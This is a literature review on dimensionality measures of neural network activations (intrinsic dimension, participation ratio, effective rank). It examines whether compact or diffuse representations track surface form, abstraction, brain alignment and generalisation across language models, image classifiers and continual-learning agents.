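Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences whose variety they could set exactly. Every sentence follows one template with 12 word categories, such as nationalities, jobs and animals, and each category has its own list of 50 words. In the most varied dataset, they chose each word independently, so there are 50¹² possible sentences. For three other datasets, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which leaves six, four or three independent choices. With groups of three, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur but "strong French doctor" can't. With groups of four, only 125,000 sentences are possible. Each word is equally common in all four datasets.

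Lee and colleagues also made a shuffled version of each dataset, with the words of every sentence in random order. Shuffling keeps the sentence length and word frequencies but destroys the meaning. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activations at every layer, using samples of 10,000 sentences, then estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and measured linear dimensionality as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

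On ordinary sentences, intrinsic dimension and the 99% count both rose with the number of free choices. More free choices make both wording and meaning more varied, so this result doesn't show which of the two the measures respond to. Shuffling sharply reduced intrinsic dimension but raised the 99% count.

Lee and colleagues measured surface complexity by the size of each dataset after compression with gzip, a common program that compresses text without using its meaning. Shuffled text compresses less well, so its files are larger. The table gives the rank correlation, across the eight datasets, between file size and each measure's average over layers.

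| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Directions for 99% of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 14M | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 70M | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.36 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A second table in the paper gives slightly different values for the same sentences, including 0.98 instead of 0.47 for Pythia 70M, but shows the same pattern. Pythia 160M is the exception because a few of its units have unusually large values. On shuffled text, fewer than 50 directions account for 99% of the variance in its middle layers.

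Among the four ordinary datasets, intrinsic dimension rises as the wording becomes more varied. Shuffling makes the files larger but lowers the intrinsic dimension. These two trends roughly cancel, so the correlations are near zero even though intrinsic dimension is related to surface complexity.

Intrinsic dimension becomes sensitive to meaning during training. Early on, the number of free choices affects it in both shuffled and ordinary text. From about step 1,000 of 143,000, the effect in shuffled text is much weaker, while in ordinary text the gap between 12 free choices and three settles at around 25 dimensions. Scores on language benchmarks begin to rise at about the same step. The 99% count already tracks file size near the start of training.

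Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimensionality reflects form and intrinsic dimension reflects meaning. The claim about form has a possible confound. They record from the last token, and the last word of an ordinary sentence always comes from the same list of 50 jobs, while in a shuffled sentence it can be any of several hundred words. The 99% count might rise simply because the final words are more varied, and ending every sentence with the same word would test this. The link between intrinsic dimension and meaning is also only approximate. Intrinsic dimension differs by 25 when the number of free choices differs by nine, so it is not a count of those choices.

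### Whether the result carries over to PR

A link between linear dimensionality and surface form may not support the proposal by Chakraborty and colleagues, because a 99% cutoff is sensitive to the tail of the spectrum, which PR largely ignores. The two measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer's activations on ordinary text have 20 eigenvalues of 5, and shuffling the text changes the spectrum to one eigenvalue of 50 and 500 of 0.1. The total variance is 100 in both cases.

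| Spectrum | Directions for 99% | ER | PR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 eigenvalues of 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One of 50, 500 of 0.1 | 491 | 45 | 4 |

By the 99% count, the shuffled text is about 25 times as diffuse. By PR it is five times as compact.

Lee and colleagues computed PR but declined to interpret it. They considered the values nonsensical because PR was below the intrinsic dimension, and a curved set can't have more intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains it. (They wrote "below" in the text but "above" in two figure captions.) That rule applies to the rank, but PR can be far below the intrinsic dimension when the spectrum has a long tail. The leading directions, up to the number given by PR, held 60 to 80% of the variance, close to the 70 to 80% in Gao and colleagues' rule of thumb. The PR values were therefore probably sound, but Lee and colleagues reported correlations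 with file size only for the other two measures.

Even if PR did track file size, the result would describe differences between inputs rather than between models. The 99% count followed surface complexity almost perfectly in every model with more than 400 million parameters, so this doesn't distinguish models that follow surface patterns from models that infer rules. The larger Pythia models also used more directions. Their 99% count grew in proportion to layer width, by 0.36 to 0.46 directions per extra unit on ordinary sentences and by about 0.62 on shuffled ones, while intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens.

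### A peak of intrinsic dimension in the middle layers

The abstract layers of a language model may be the ones with the highest intrinsic dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models of similar size: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and the older OPT 6.7B. Each has 32 layers of 4,096 units. The inputs were 20-token extracts from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The researchers used only the last token of each extract, as Lee and colleagues did.

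Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE, an estimator that extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. In a smooth set of dimension D, the number of points within a given distance grows as that distance to the power D, so the 64th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/D) times as far away as the 32nd. A ratio of 1.07 corresponds to about 10 dimensions, and 1.023 to about 30. Skipping the nearest neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. For each model and collection of text, Cheng and colleagues looked for a range of neighbours over which the estimate was stable.

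In four of the models, intrinsic dimension began to rise at around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models showed no peak, and intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer when the text was shuffled. The peak is therefore learned and depends on word order.

To find out what information the peak layers hold, Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's activations for each of five tasks:

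| Type | What the classifier has to detect |
| --- | --- |
| Surface | The length of the sentence |
| Surface | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains |
| Syntactic | Two neighbouring words in swapped order |
| Semantic | Two clauses in swapped order |
| Semantic | A noun or verb replaced by a random one |

Accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at the start of the peak or shortly before it. Accuracy on word content also fell, then partly recovered in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to output a word. Accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks rose and reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also reached their final accuracy within the peak.

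Peak layers in different models are also more similar to each other than to their own models' input layers. Cheng and colleagues found each extract's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked among the extract's neighbours at other layers, both within and across models. Nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be distant at the first layer, so the peak layers group texts by something other than their initial encoding. Nearest neighbours at one model's peak were usually also close neighbours at another's.

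These results associate abstract information with high dimensionality only up to the peak in intrinsic dimension. After the peak, intrinsic dimension falls while accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks stays about the same. A model may need extra dimensions to work out the structure of a sentence, but it evidently doesn't need them to keep the result. The tasks are also a weak test of abstraction, because the classifier is trained on some sentences and scored on similar ones. This tests ordinary decoding rather than cross-condition generalisation.

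Models with an earlier peak were better at predicting text. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, the start of the peak had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity (p = 0.01). Higher peaks went with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both figures come from only five models, and one of them, OPT, has an unusually late peak. If OPT also had the three highest surprisals, those three points alone would give a correlation of about 0.48 for the start of the peak, even if the other 12 showed no relationship. Differences between the collections may also contribute to the result for height, since every model had a lower peak on the novels.

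### A dip in the middle layers during arithmetic

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with intrinsic dimension falling in the middle layers while a model works through school mathematics problems. In the same layers, abstract rules became easier to decode and the identity of individual tokens became harder. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and four others gave similar results.

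Their test of abstraction is the closest in this literature to the one the proposal needs. They wrote six patterns of repetition, such as ABBA and ABAB, in two vocabularies with no words in common. ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". Each sequence contains two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear classifier to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on sequences in the other, so word identity could not help. This is a test of cross-condition generalisation, with vocabulary as the condition.

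The baseline for that classifier is 50% rather than one in six, because the three visible words of the unfinished copy narrow the six patterns to two. If they match AAB, for example, the pattern is AABA or AABB. Guessing between those two would be right half the time, so only accuracy above 50% implies that a layer also holds information from the completed examples.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two vocabularies using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two sets of activations agree on which inputs are similar. Agreement was higher in the middle layers, but part of it could reflect pattern length, because the comparison mixed three-word and four-word patterns. The classifier test avoids this problem because all its patterns have four words.

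Cheng et al. and Zhang et al. agree that abstract information is easy to read from the middle layers, but disagree on whether dimensionality is high or low there. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because one group found the peak in Llama 3 8B and the other found the dip in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Their methods differ in several other ways.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
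| --- | --- | --- |
| Text for measuring dimension | Samples of 10,000 separate extracts | Answers to 50 mathematics problems |
| Positions | Last token of each extract | Up to 30 successive positions per answer |
| Estimator | GRIDE, usually around the 32nd neighbour | Distances to the 20 nearest neighbours |
| Meaning of "abstract" | Sensitive to syntax and sense | Same pattern in different words |
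| Input to the classifiers | The residual stream | What one layer adds to the residual stream |

The choice of positions may matter most. Zhang and colleagues used 50 problems and at most 30 positions from each, so they had no more than 1,500 points, many of them successive steps of the same answer. Activations in the middle layers carry a lot of context, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a point there might mostly come from the same answer. The estimate would then describe how activations move along one answer, which could be a simple path, rather than how they vary across problems. In early layers, where the current token matters more, the nearest neighbours would more often come from other answers. Repeating the measurement with one position from each of several thousand problems would show whether the dip remains.

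Zhang and colleagues decoded token identity from what each layer adds to the residual stream, so their result is narrower than it seems. Because a transformer's layers add to the stream without erasing it, a token's identity can remain there for later layers to use even if no middle layer writes it again. Cheng and colleagues found a drop in word content in the stream itself, which is better evidence that surface information becomes less accessible.

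Zhang and colleagues also did not measure dimensionality on the inputs that tested abstraction. They found the dip in dimensionality on mathematics problems but decoded the rules from short word patterns. Measuring dimensionality on the word patterns would connect the two results. The eight-model study similarly measured PR on English instructions but scored the models on strings of letters.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the models to see which ones mattered. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, they ranked the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) by how much each one appeared to combine information instead of passing it on. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first and slowest when they removed the passing-on heads first. In the other models, the combining heads were concentrated away from the first and last layers.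 The removal experiment provides causal evidence that some heads matter more than others for reasoning, but not evidence about compactness, because it selected heads by a different property and did not set out to change the dimensionality.

### Good embeddings from the middle layers

A layer's activations can be turned into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text, for example in a search engine. Skean and colleagues tested the layers of several models on 32 embedding tasks and found that middle layers often did better than the last one. They attributed this to a balance in the middle layers, which discard detail but keep what matters about the text.

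There is good evidence that middle layers yield better embeddings than the last layer, but it is doubtful that compression is the reason. Skean and colleagues measured compression by the entropy across the tokens of a text, and massive activations on a single token can account for much of the drop in that entropy. A nearly constant first token does little to explain why the other tokens yield good embeddings. A simpler possible explanation is that the last layer has specialised in predicting the next token, which would make middle layers better whether their ordinary tokens were compact or diffuse.

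### The peak and the human brain

Middle layers also best predict brain activity in people listening to speech. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) linked this to the peak of intrinsic dimension. They used brain scans from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who heard one half-hour podcast. For each layer of six OPT and Pythia models, they fitted a linear regression from the layer's activations to the brain responses and tested it on held-out data.

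Layers with higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. For the scans, the rank correlation across layers was between 0.82 and 0.94 in five of the six models and 0.33 in the sixth, Pythia 160M. For the electrodes, it was at least 0.82 in all six. The best layer was usually close to the peak in intrinsic dimension. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 13 of 32, and the best layers were 14 for the scans and 11 for the electrodes. Next-word prediction did not explain the pattern, since it kept improving up to the last layer.

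Unlike most work on layers, this study also reports results for PR. The table gives the average correlation across layers between each linear measure and how well the layers predict one participant's scans.

| Model | Directions for 99% of variance | PR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 125M | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| OPT 13B | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.86 | −0.05 |

In the three OPT models, layers with more diffuse activations predicted brain activity better, as did layers with a high intrinsic dimension. In Pythia 6.9B, PR generally kept rising with depth instead of peaking in the middle, and the relationship between diffuse activations and brain prediction disappeared. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also found that the linear measures correlated poorly with a layer's performance on semantic tasks. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a layer's PR indicates abstraction,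 and it suggests that neither a high nor a low PR is a reliable sign of it.

High intrinsic dimension is not enough to predict brain responses well. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested this by giving each word a random list of numbers and passing it through random wave-shaped functions. These features can have any intrinsic dimension but contain nothing learned about language. Predictions from them levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with the brain responses, even with an intrinsic dimension above 150. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a far lower intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues concluded that high dimensionality is a by-product of learning rich features.

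Two fine-tuning experiments on WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, support that view. Training its ninth layer to predict the brain scans increased both the layer's semantic content and its intrinsic dimension. Training the same layer to match Llama 3's activations for the same stories improved semantic content and brain prediction but did not increase intrinsic dimension.

### Harder inputs and more concentrated states

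*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs at the same layer and found more concentrated activity on harder problems. One might expect the opposite if compact activations indicated that a model had found the rule, since activity would then be more concentrated on problems the model can handle.

They looked at the last token's activations at the last layer and measured how unevenly the values are spread over the units. Their main score, top-10% energy, is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from the largest tenth of its values. If the values followed a bell curve, the share would be about 44%, and a higher share means a sparser vector. Jin and colleagues varied difficulty in four ways:

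- mathematics problems with higher difficulty ratings
- multiple-choice questions with five or ten extra wrong answers
- a context that contradicts what the model learned in training
- longer contexts

Last-layer activations became sparser in all four cases. On MATH-500, a set of problems at five levels of difficulty, every sparsity score for Qwen2.5-7B correlated with difficulty at more than 0.89 in absolute value. Individual problems were much noisier. On 10,000 problems from a larger set, the p-values were below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value and would explain only 5% of the variance. The effect was weak or absent in the middle layers and clear only near the end of the network.

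Prompt length may explain part of the trend. Extra answers and longer contexts both lengthen the prompt, and harder mathematics problems may be longer too. Contradictory contexts control for length better because they need not be longer than truthful ones. With contradictory contexts, the average top-10% energy rose by about 0.05.

Jin and colleagues attribute sparse activations to unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a small transformer on an artificial set of facts and rules, its activations first became more concentrated, then spread out again on the material it had mastered. On this account, concentrated activations can indicate that the model has not learned to represent an input fully.

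Sparsity of this kind, however, describes how one vector's values are distributed over the units, whereas PR describes how a set of vectors varies. Suppose that each of 1,000 inputs activates a different one of 1,000 units. Every vector is as sparse as possible, but PR is 999. If all the units instead rise and fall together, no vector is sparse, and PR is 1. The finding therefore does not contradict the proposal, but it undermines the intuition that concentrated activity means the model has understood. One of the scores that Jin and colleagues use is also called "effective rank", but they compute it from a single vector, so it can't be the ER of a covariance matrix.

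Other kinds of difficulty raise dimensionality. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that more complex grammatical constructions had higher intrinsic dimension than simpler ones in six language models. For example, they compared clauses nested inside one another ("the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped") with clauses that follow one another ("the dog chased the cat that caught the rat"). The depth at which the differences appeared varied by construction.

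Whether the measured value rises or falls therefore depends on both the input and the measure. Complex grammar raises intrinsic dimension, shuffled words lower it but raise the 99% count, and hard questions make the last layer's vectors sparser. This complicates Chakraborty and colleagues' suggestion of treating a sudden rise in PR or ER as a warning of unfamiliar material. An operator would first have to find out how each measure responds to the relevant kinds of input, and would then have to watch for falls as well as rises.

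## Training studies: following dimensionality and changing it

Researchers can also follow one network as it trains and check whether it generalises better as PR or ER falls. This avoids comparing different models or layers, but almost everything about a network changes during training, so something other than dimensionality may cause the improvement. A stronger test is to change the training so that it raises or lowers dimensionality, provided that the data, the task and the information the network keeps stay the same.

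### Three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They ran checkpoints (saved copies) of each model on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last token's activations at the last layer.

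They computed two measures from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The first is ER, which they call RankMe, although that name originally meant the version based on singular values. The second is αReQ, the exponent α in these models' spectra, where the kth eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/k^α. A larger α means a steeper spectrum and more compact activations.

The models' prediction error fell almost steadily, but ER fell, rose and fell again:

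1. During warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing, the activations quickly collapsed onto a few directions. Text that OLMo-2 7B generated after 1,000 steps mostly repeats the same few words.
2. ER then grew two- to threefold.
3. Later, variance concentrated in the leading directions again and ER fell.

The pattern appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both the middle layers and the last layer. OLMo-2 7B also showed signs of another expansion and compression late in training.

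### What improved in each phase

During the expansion, the models learned which short sequences of tokens are common in their training data. To measure this, Li and colleagues built a predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed that run. On a set of trivia questions, the run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, so the predictor relies on very local patterns. The rank correlation between its probabilities and those of the Pythia models rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of it, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

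Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, rose mostly during compression, starting around when the match with the simple predictor levelled off. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires the model to combine information from further back in the text.

This sequence resembles what Chakraborty and colleagues proposed. The models' activations became more diffuse while the models learned literal sequences, then more compact when the models began to improve at a task that requires more than literal sequences. But answering trivia questions also requires facts, which a model accumulates by reading more text, and neither test asks a model to apply a rule to new symbols.

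Across checkpoints, ER correlated with SciQ accuracy at between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and at −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B, all with very small p-values. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate whether or not they are related. Wang counts each training run as a single observation for this reason. By that standard there are six observations, and five of them are models trained on the same data in the same order.

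Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a toy model that has no abstract rule to learn. It consists of a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier, trained with the same kind of loss as a language model. The common classes separate first, and ER rises as they move apart. The rare classes separate later. Because there are fewer features than classes, the rare classes have to share directions with the common ones. Strong directions also grow faster than weak ones, so the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others and ER falls. When all classes were equally common, or the model had enough features, ER only rose and levelled off. A fall in ER late in pretraining could therefore result from uneven word frequencies and limited layer width, without any change in how abstractly the model represents its input.

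### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it useful. Li and colleagues tracked ER in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of this further training. ER rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and during preference training, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct.

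Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied. On competition mathematics, the model solved more problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. More compact activations accompanied greater reliability and less exploration. The comparison doesn't show whether compactness contributed to either, because the reward changed what the model was learning to do.

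Another experiment fits the proposal better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of dialogues. Checkpoints with more pretraining did better on held-out dialogues from the same set but worse on a different set, although a figure caption describes performance on the different set as levelling off. ER rose with the amount of pretraining, so either could explain the result.

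Fine-tuning doesn't always raise ER. In Wang's experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, last-layer ER fell from 192 in the pretrained model to 175 after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Wang also fine-tuned the model in ways meant to damage it. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind, with loss and ER measured on the same held-out text.

| Fine-tuning | Loss | ER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 175 |
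| One type of instruction only | 2.59 | 179 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher | 3.15 | 183 |
| Eight examples, repeated throughout | 4.43 | 329 |

Training repeatedly on the same eight examples raised the loss by 75% and nearly doubled ER. This is the clearest case of verbatim memorisation, diffuse activations and poor generalisation occurring together. But Wang changed the data rather than the dimensionality, so the rise in ER may be a by-product of memorisation. The high learning rate also badly damaged the model, but it changed ER by no more than the variation between runs.

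Wang then tested whether an alarm based on several spectral measures could warn of damage. The alarm responded to both rises and falls in these measures, and detected all three kinds of damage tested within 10 to 60 steps. But it detected damage earlier than an alarm based on held-out loss in only one of nine tests, by a single 10-step interval, and it raised false alarms during healthy training. This weakens the case for monitoring PR and ER, at least when an operator can measure the loss on ordinary text.

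### Expansion and compression in image classifiers

In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class's activations in small image classifiers, before and after training. Early layers expanded the dimension and later layers compressed it. Training mostly strengthened this pattern, although by one of their two estimates, training raised the dimension at every layer of one network.

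They attributed the compression to noise. Networks usually train on small random batches of examples, which makes each update to the weights slightly random. Recanatesi and colleagues modelled this as random noise of variance σ² in a network's output weights, and showed that it adds a penalty to the loss:

σ² × (sum of all squared hidden activations)

The penalty applies to activity in every direction, but only activity in the directions that the output weights use helps the network reduce its error, so activity in the other directions shrinks to zero. PR does not depend on the overall size of the activations, so the penalty lowers dimensionality only because activity shrinks more in some directions than in others.

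Adding noise to the weights of a seven-layer network strengthened the compression, as did using smaller batches. These experiments measured the effect on dimensionality, not on test accuracy, and Recanatesi and colleagues noted that no formal link between the two was known. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that an effective rank fell by a factor of up to 300 during the training of image classifiers, and that it fell most in larger networks. This effective rank is a different measure from ER, because it can be as low as zero and ER is never below 1.

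### Stronger regularisation

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) compared dimensionality with accuracy in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. They trained image classifiers with varying amounts of weight decay and of dropout, two common forms of regularisation (changes to training that discourage overfitting). Dropout randomly switches off units during training. All the networks classified their training images perfectly.

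More regularisation steadily lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer. Validation accuracy rose at first, then fell rapidly beyond the best setting, even though the last layer's dimension kept falling. The network's peak intrinsic dimension, which occurred in an early layer, began to fall at about the same regularisation strength as accuracy did. Brown and colleagues concluded that a network needs a rich set of early features as well as a simple final representation. The ratio of the peak dimension to the last layer's dimension tracked accuracy across the networks.

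A low dimension at the last layer is therefore not enough for good generalisation. The experiment also doesn't show that low dimension helps, because dropout adds noise and weight decay shrinks the weights, and either effect could improve accuracy independently of dimension.

Brown and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. They trained 16 small transformers on modular division, where x divided by y is the whole number z, below a fixed prime p, for which z × y and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p is 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. The intrinsic dimension of a network's last layer dropped when the network began to answer unseen problems correctly. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in networks that grokked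 and 16.2 in those that did not.

This task tests the proposal better than image classification does. Memorised answers don't help with unseen pairs of numbers, so a network that answers nearly all such pairs correctly must have learned something general about the operation. But each number appeared in training, so the task doesn't test new symbols. The drop in dimension could also be a result of learning the rule rather than a cause, and it is a drop in intrinsic dimension, which doesn't necessarily mean a lower PR.

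### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

Making a layer narrow forces its activations to be low-dimensional, rather than only encouraging it. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) did this in a reservoir network, which has 500 units with fixed random connections and where only the layers that read from those units are trained.

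Rajpal and Goodman trained a network to predict the next step of ten time series, which they made by randomly rotating a system with three hidden variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, into ten dimensions. They trained it on many rotations of three systems, then tested it on new rotations and on three unseen systems. With a trained bottleneck layer between the reservoir and the output, the network generalised to both. Without that layer, it learned the training data but failed both tests, so Rajpal and Goodman concluded that the bottleneck was necessary.

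The best bottleneck width was ten units, which matches the number of time series rather than the number of hidden variables, which was three. Narrower bottlenecks gave worse predictions, and wider ones were only slightly worse than the best. Activity in the bottleneck was still roughly three-dimensional.

A ten-unit bottleneck doesn't limit the functions this network can compute. The bottleneck and the output layer are both linear, so together they multiply the reservoir's 500 values by a single matrix with ten rows, one per predicted series. That matrix would have a rank of at most ten even without the bottleneck. If the comparison network applies the same kind of linear output layer directly to the reservoir, it can compute every function that the bottleneck allows. The benefit would then have to come from how training finds the weights. Gradient descent trains the bottleneck, while a form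 of linear regression fits the output layer. Training a 500-unit layer in place of the bottleneck would test this explanation. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise in this way without a compressed representation.

### Predicting further ahead

Ratzon and Barak changed the task instead of the network. In their simplest version, a network receives a position in a row of S positions and a move of up to A steps in either direction, where A is the prediction horizon, and has to predict the new position. The input codes contain no information about which positions are neighbours.

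With a short horizon, deep networks solved the task with disorganised, high-dimensional activations. As the horizon grew, the PR of the last hidden layer fell, and the activations came to follow the order of the positions. This happened at a horizon proportional to S.

The explanation is that deep networks are biased towards low rank, and longer moves change the data so that fewer directions dominate the best linear predictor. Ratzon and Barak derived a formula for the predictor's PR in a circular version of the task. With 100 positions, the formula gives a PR of 32 when moves are at most one step and 4 when they are at most ten.

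Another experiment tested generalisation with images. A network received a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to draw the digit for the sum. Some combinations never appeared in training. Networks trained with longer horizons had a lower PR and were more accurate on these combinations, though results varied widely between networks.

This is some of the best evidence for the proposal, because it uses PR and requires a network to apply a rule to unseen cases. But a longer horizon also adds more combinations to the training data, which gives the network more examples to learn addition from. The compact activations may be a consequence of learning addition. PR also doesn't always fall as the horizon grows. In a type of network that learns by correcting local prediction errors, PR was lowest when the horizon was about half the number of positions, and rose again at longer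 horizons.

### Training that prevents collapse

Some training methods deliberately keep activations spread across many directions. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, often by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops. The network can do this most easily by giving every picture the same output, which is useless. In a milder failure, its outputs vary along only a few directions.

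*VICReg* (2021) prevents both with two extra terms in the loss. The variance term penalises any output unit whose standard deviation falls below a target, usually 1. The covariance term, as *Radial-VCReg* (2026) writes it out, is

c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of different units

where C is the covariance matrix and d the number of units. This term has a direct relationship to PR. If every unit has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues sum to d and their squares sum to d + dc, so

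PR = d² / (d + dc) = d / (1 + c)

With the variances held at 1, lowering the covariance term is therefore the same as raising PR, up to its maximum of d. A similar method, Barlow Twins, uses the correlations between the outputs for the two versions of a picture. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that Barlow Twins strengthens each unit's correlation with itself across the two versions, whereas VICReg maintains each unit's variance within one version.

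VICReg is a problem for the idea that diffuse activations follow the surface form. It trains a network to ignore surface changes such as cropping while spreading its outputs over as many directions as possible. These goals are compatible because the outputs can differ between pictures in many ways while staying the same across versions of one picture.

Effective rank can also help researchers choose between trained networks. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used linear classifiers on 11 datasets to compare 110 networks trained with five self-supervised methods. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank, computed from singular values, usually supported more accurate classifiers, including on unfamiliar kinds of images. Choosing training settings by effective rank alone, rather than with labelled data, lowered ImageNet accuracy by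 less than half a percentage point on average.

Garrido and colleagues explain that a linear classifier can't add directions that its input lacks, so too few directions limit how many classes it can separate. Raising the rank above the number of classes brings no further benefit of this kind. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and warn against comparing networks trained with different methods. In one case, the VICReg network with the highest rank did not have the best accuracy when tested on car models.

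The researchers also varied loss weights, learning rates and other settings, so these networks differed in more than rank. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that variance and covariance terms kept ER higher through most of a network for brain scans, but cautions that higher ER doesn't in itself mean a network distinguishes diseases better. The terms can also fail to raise rank. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), one anti-collapse term kept ER up in some runs, but a competing part of the loss outweighed it in another.

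### Low rank and the loss of plasticity

A network that trains on one task after another may gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Low rank often accompanies it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) trained several kinds of network on 40 image tasks in sequence. As performance declined, effective rank fell, and more units went dead or duplicated one another. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports a similar fall in effective rank in a single agent whose performance collapsed while it was learning several Atari games.

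In reinforcement learning, effective rank can fall partly because of the training targets. Many agents learn to predict future rewards partly from their own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that effective rank collapsed under bootstrapping while the error in the predicted rewards grew. When the researchers trained on the rewards that actually followed instead, the rank didn't collapse. This shows that bootstrapping causes the collapse, but not that the collapse causes the errors, because changing the targets could affect both.

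Later studies found the link less reliable. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent whose rank stayed very low for millions of frames, then rose sharply shortly before the agent solved its task. It concludes that extreme collapse prevents learning but that milder differences in rank are not very informative on their own. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) warns that rank can be misleading unless other factors are controlled. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), one type of network kept the highest-rank weights in every setting but still lost much of its plasticity in some. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites further counterexamples.

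Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tried to prevent this problem. They found that before a network stops learning, small weight changes in most directions come to have little effect on the loss. They added one regularisation term to keep the effective rank of the activations high and another to keep the weights small. Together, the two terms preserved plasticity as well as or better than existing methods, but this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the higher rank.

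The ability to learn the next task is also different from generalisation on the current one. For example, image classifiers that represent each class compactly could be accurate on those classes and still transfer poorly to new ones.

### Changing rank and little else

Most of these interventions changed something else besides dimensionality.

| Change | Dimensionality | Performance | What else changed |
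| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the weights | Lower | Not measured | Noise |
| More dropout or weight decay | Lower at the last layer | Better, then worse | Noise or size of weights |
| Added bottleneck layer | Limited by its width | Better on new systems | How the network learns its weights |
| Longer prediction horizon | Lower, up to a point | Better on new combinations | Task and amount of data |
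| Eight repeated examples | Higher | Worse | Data |
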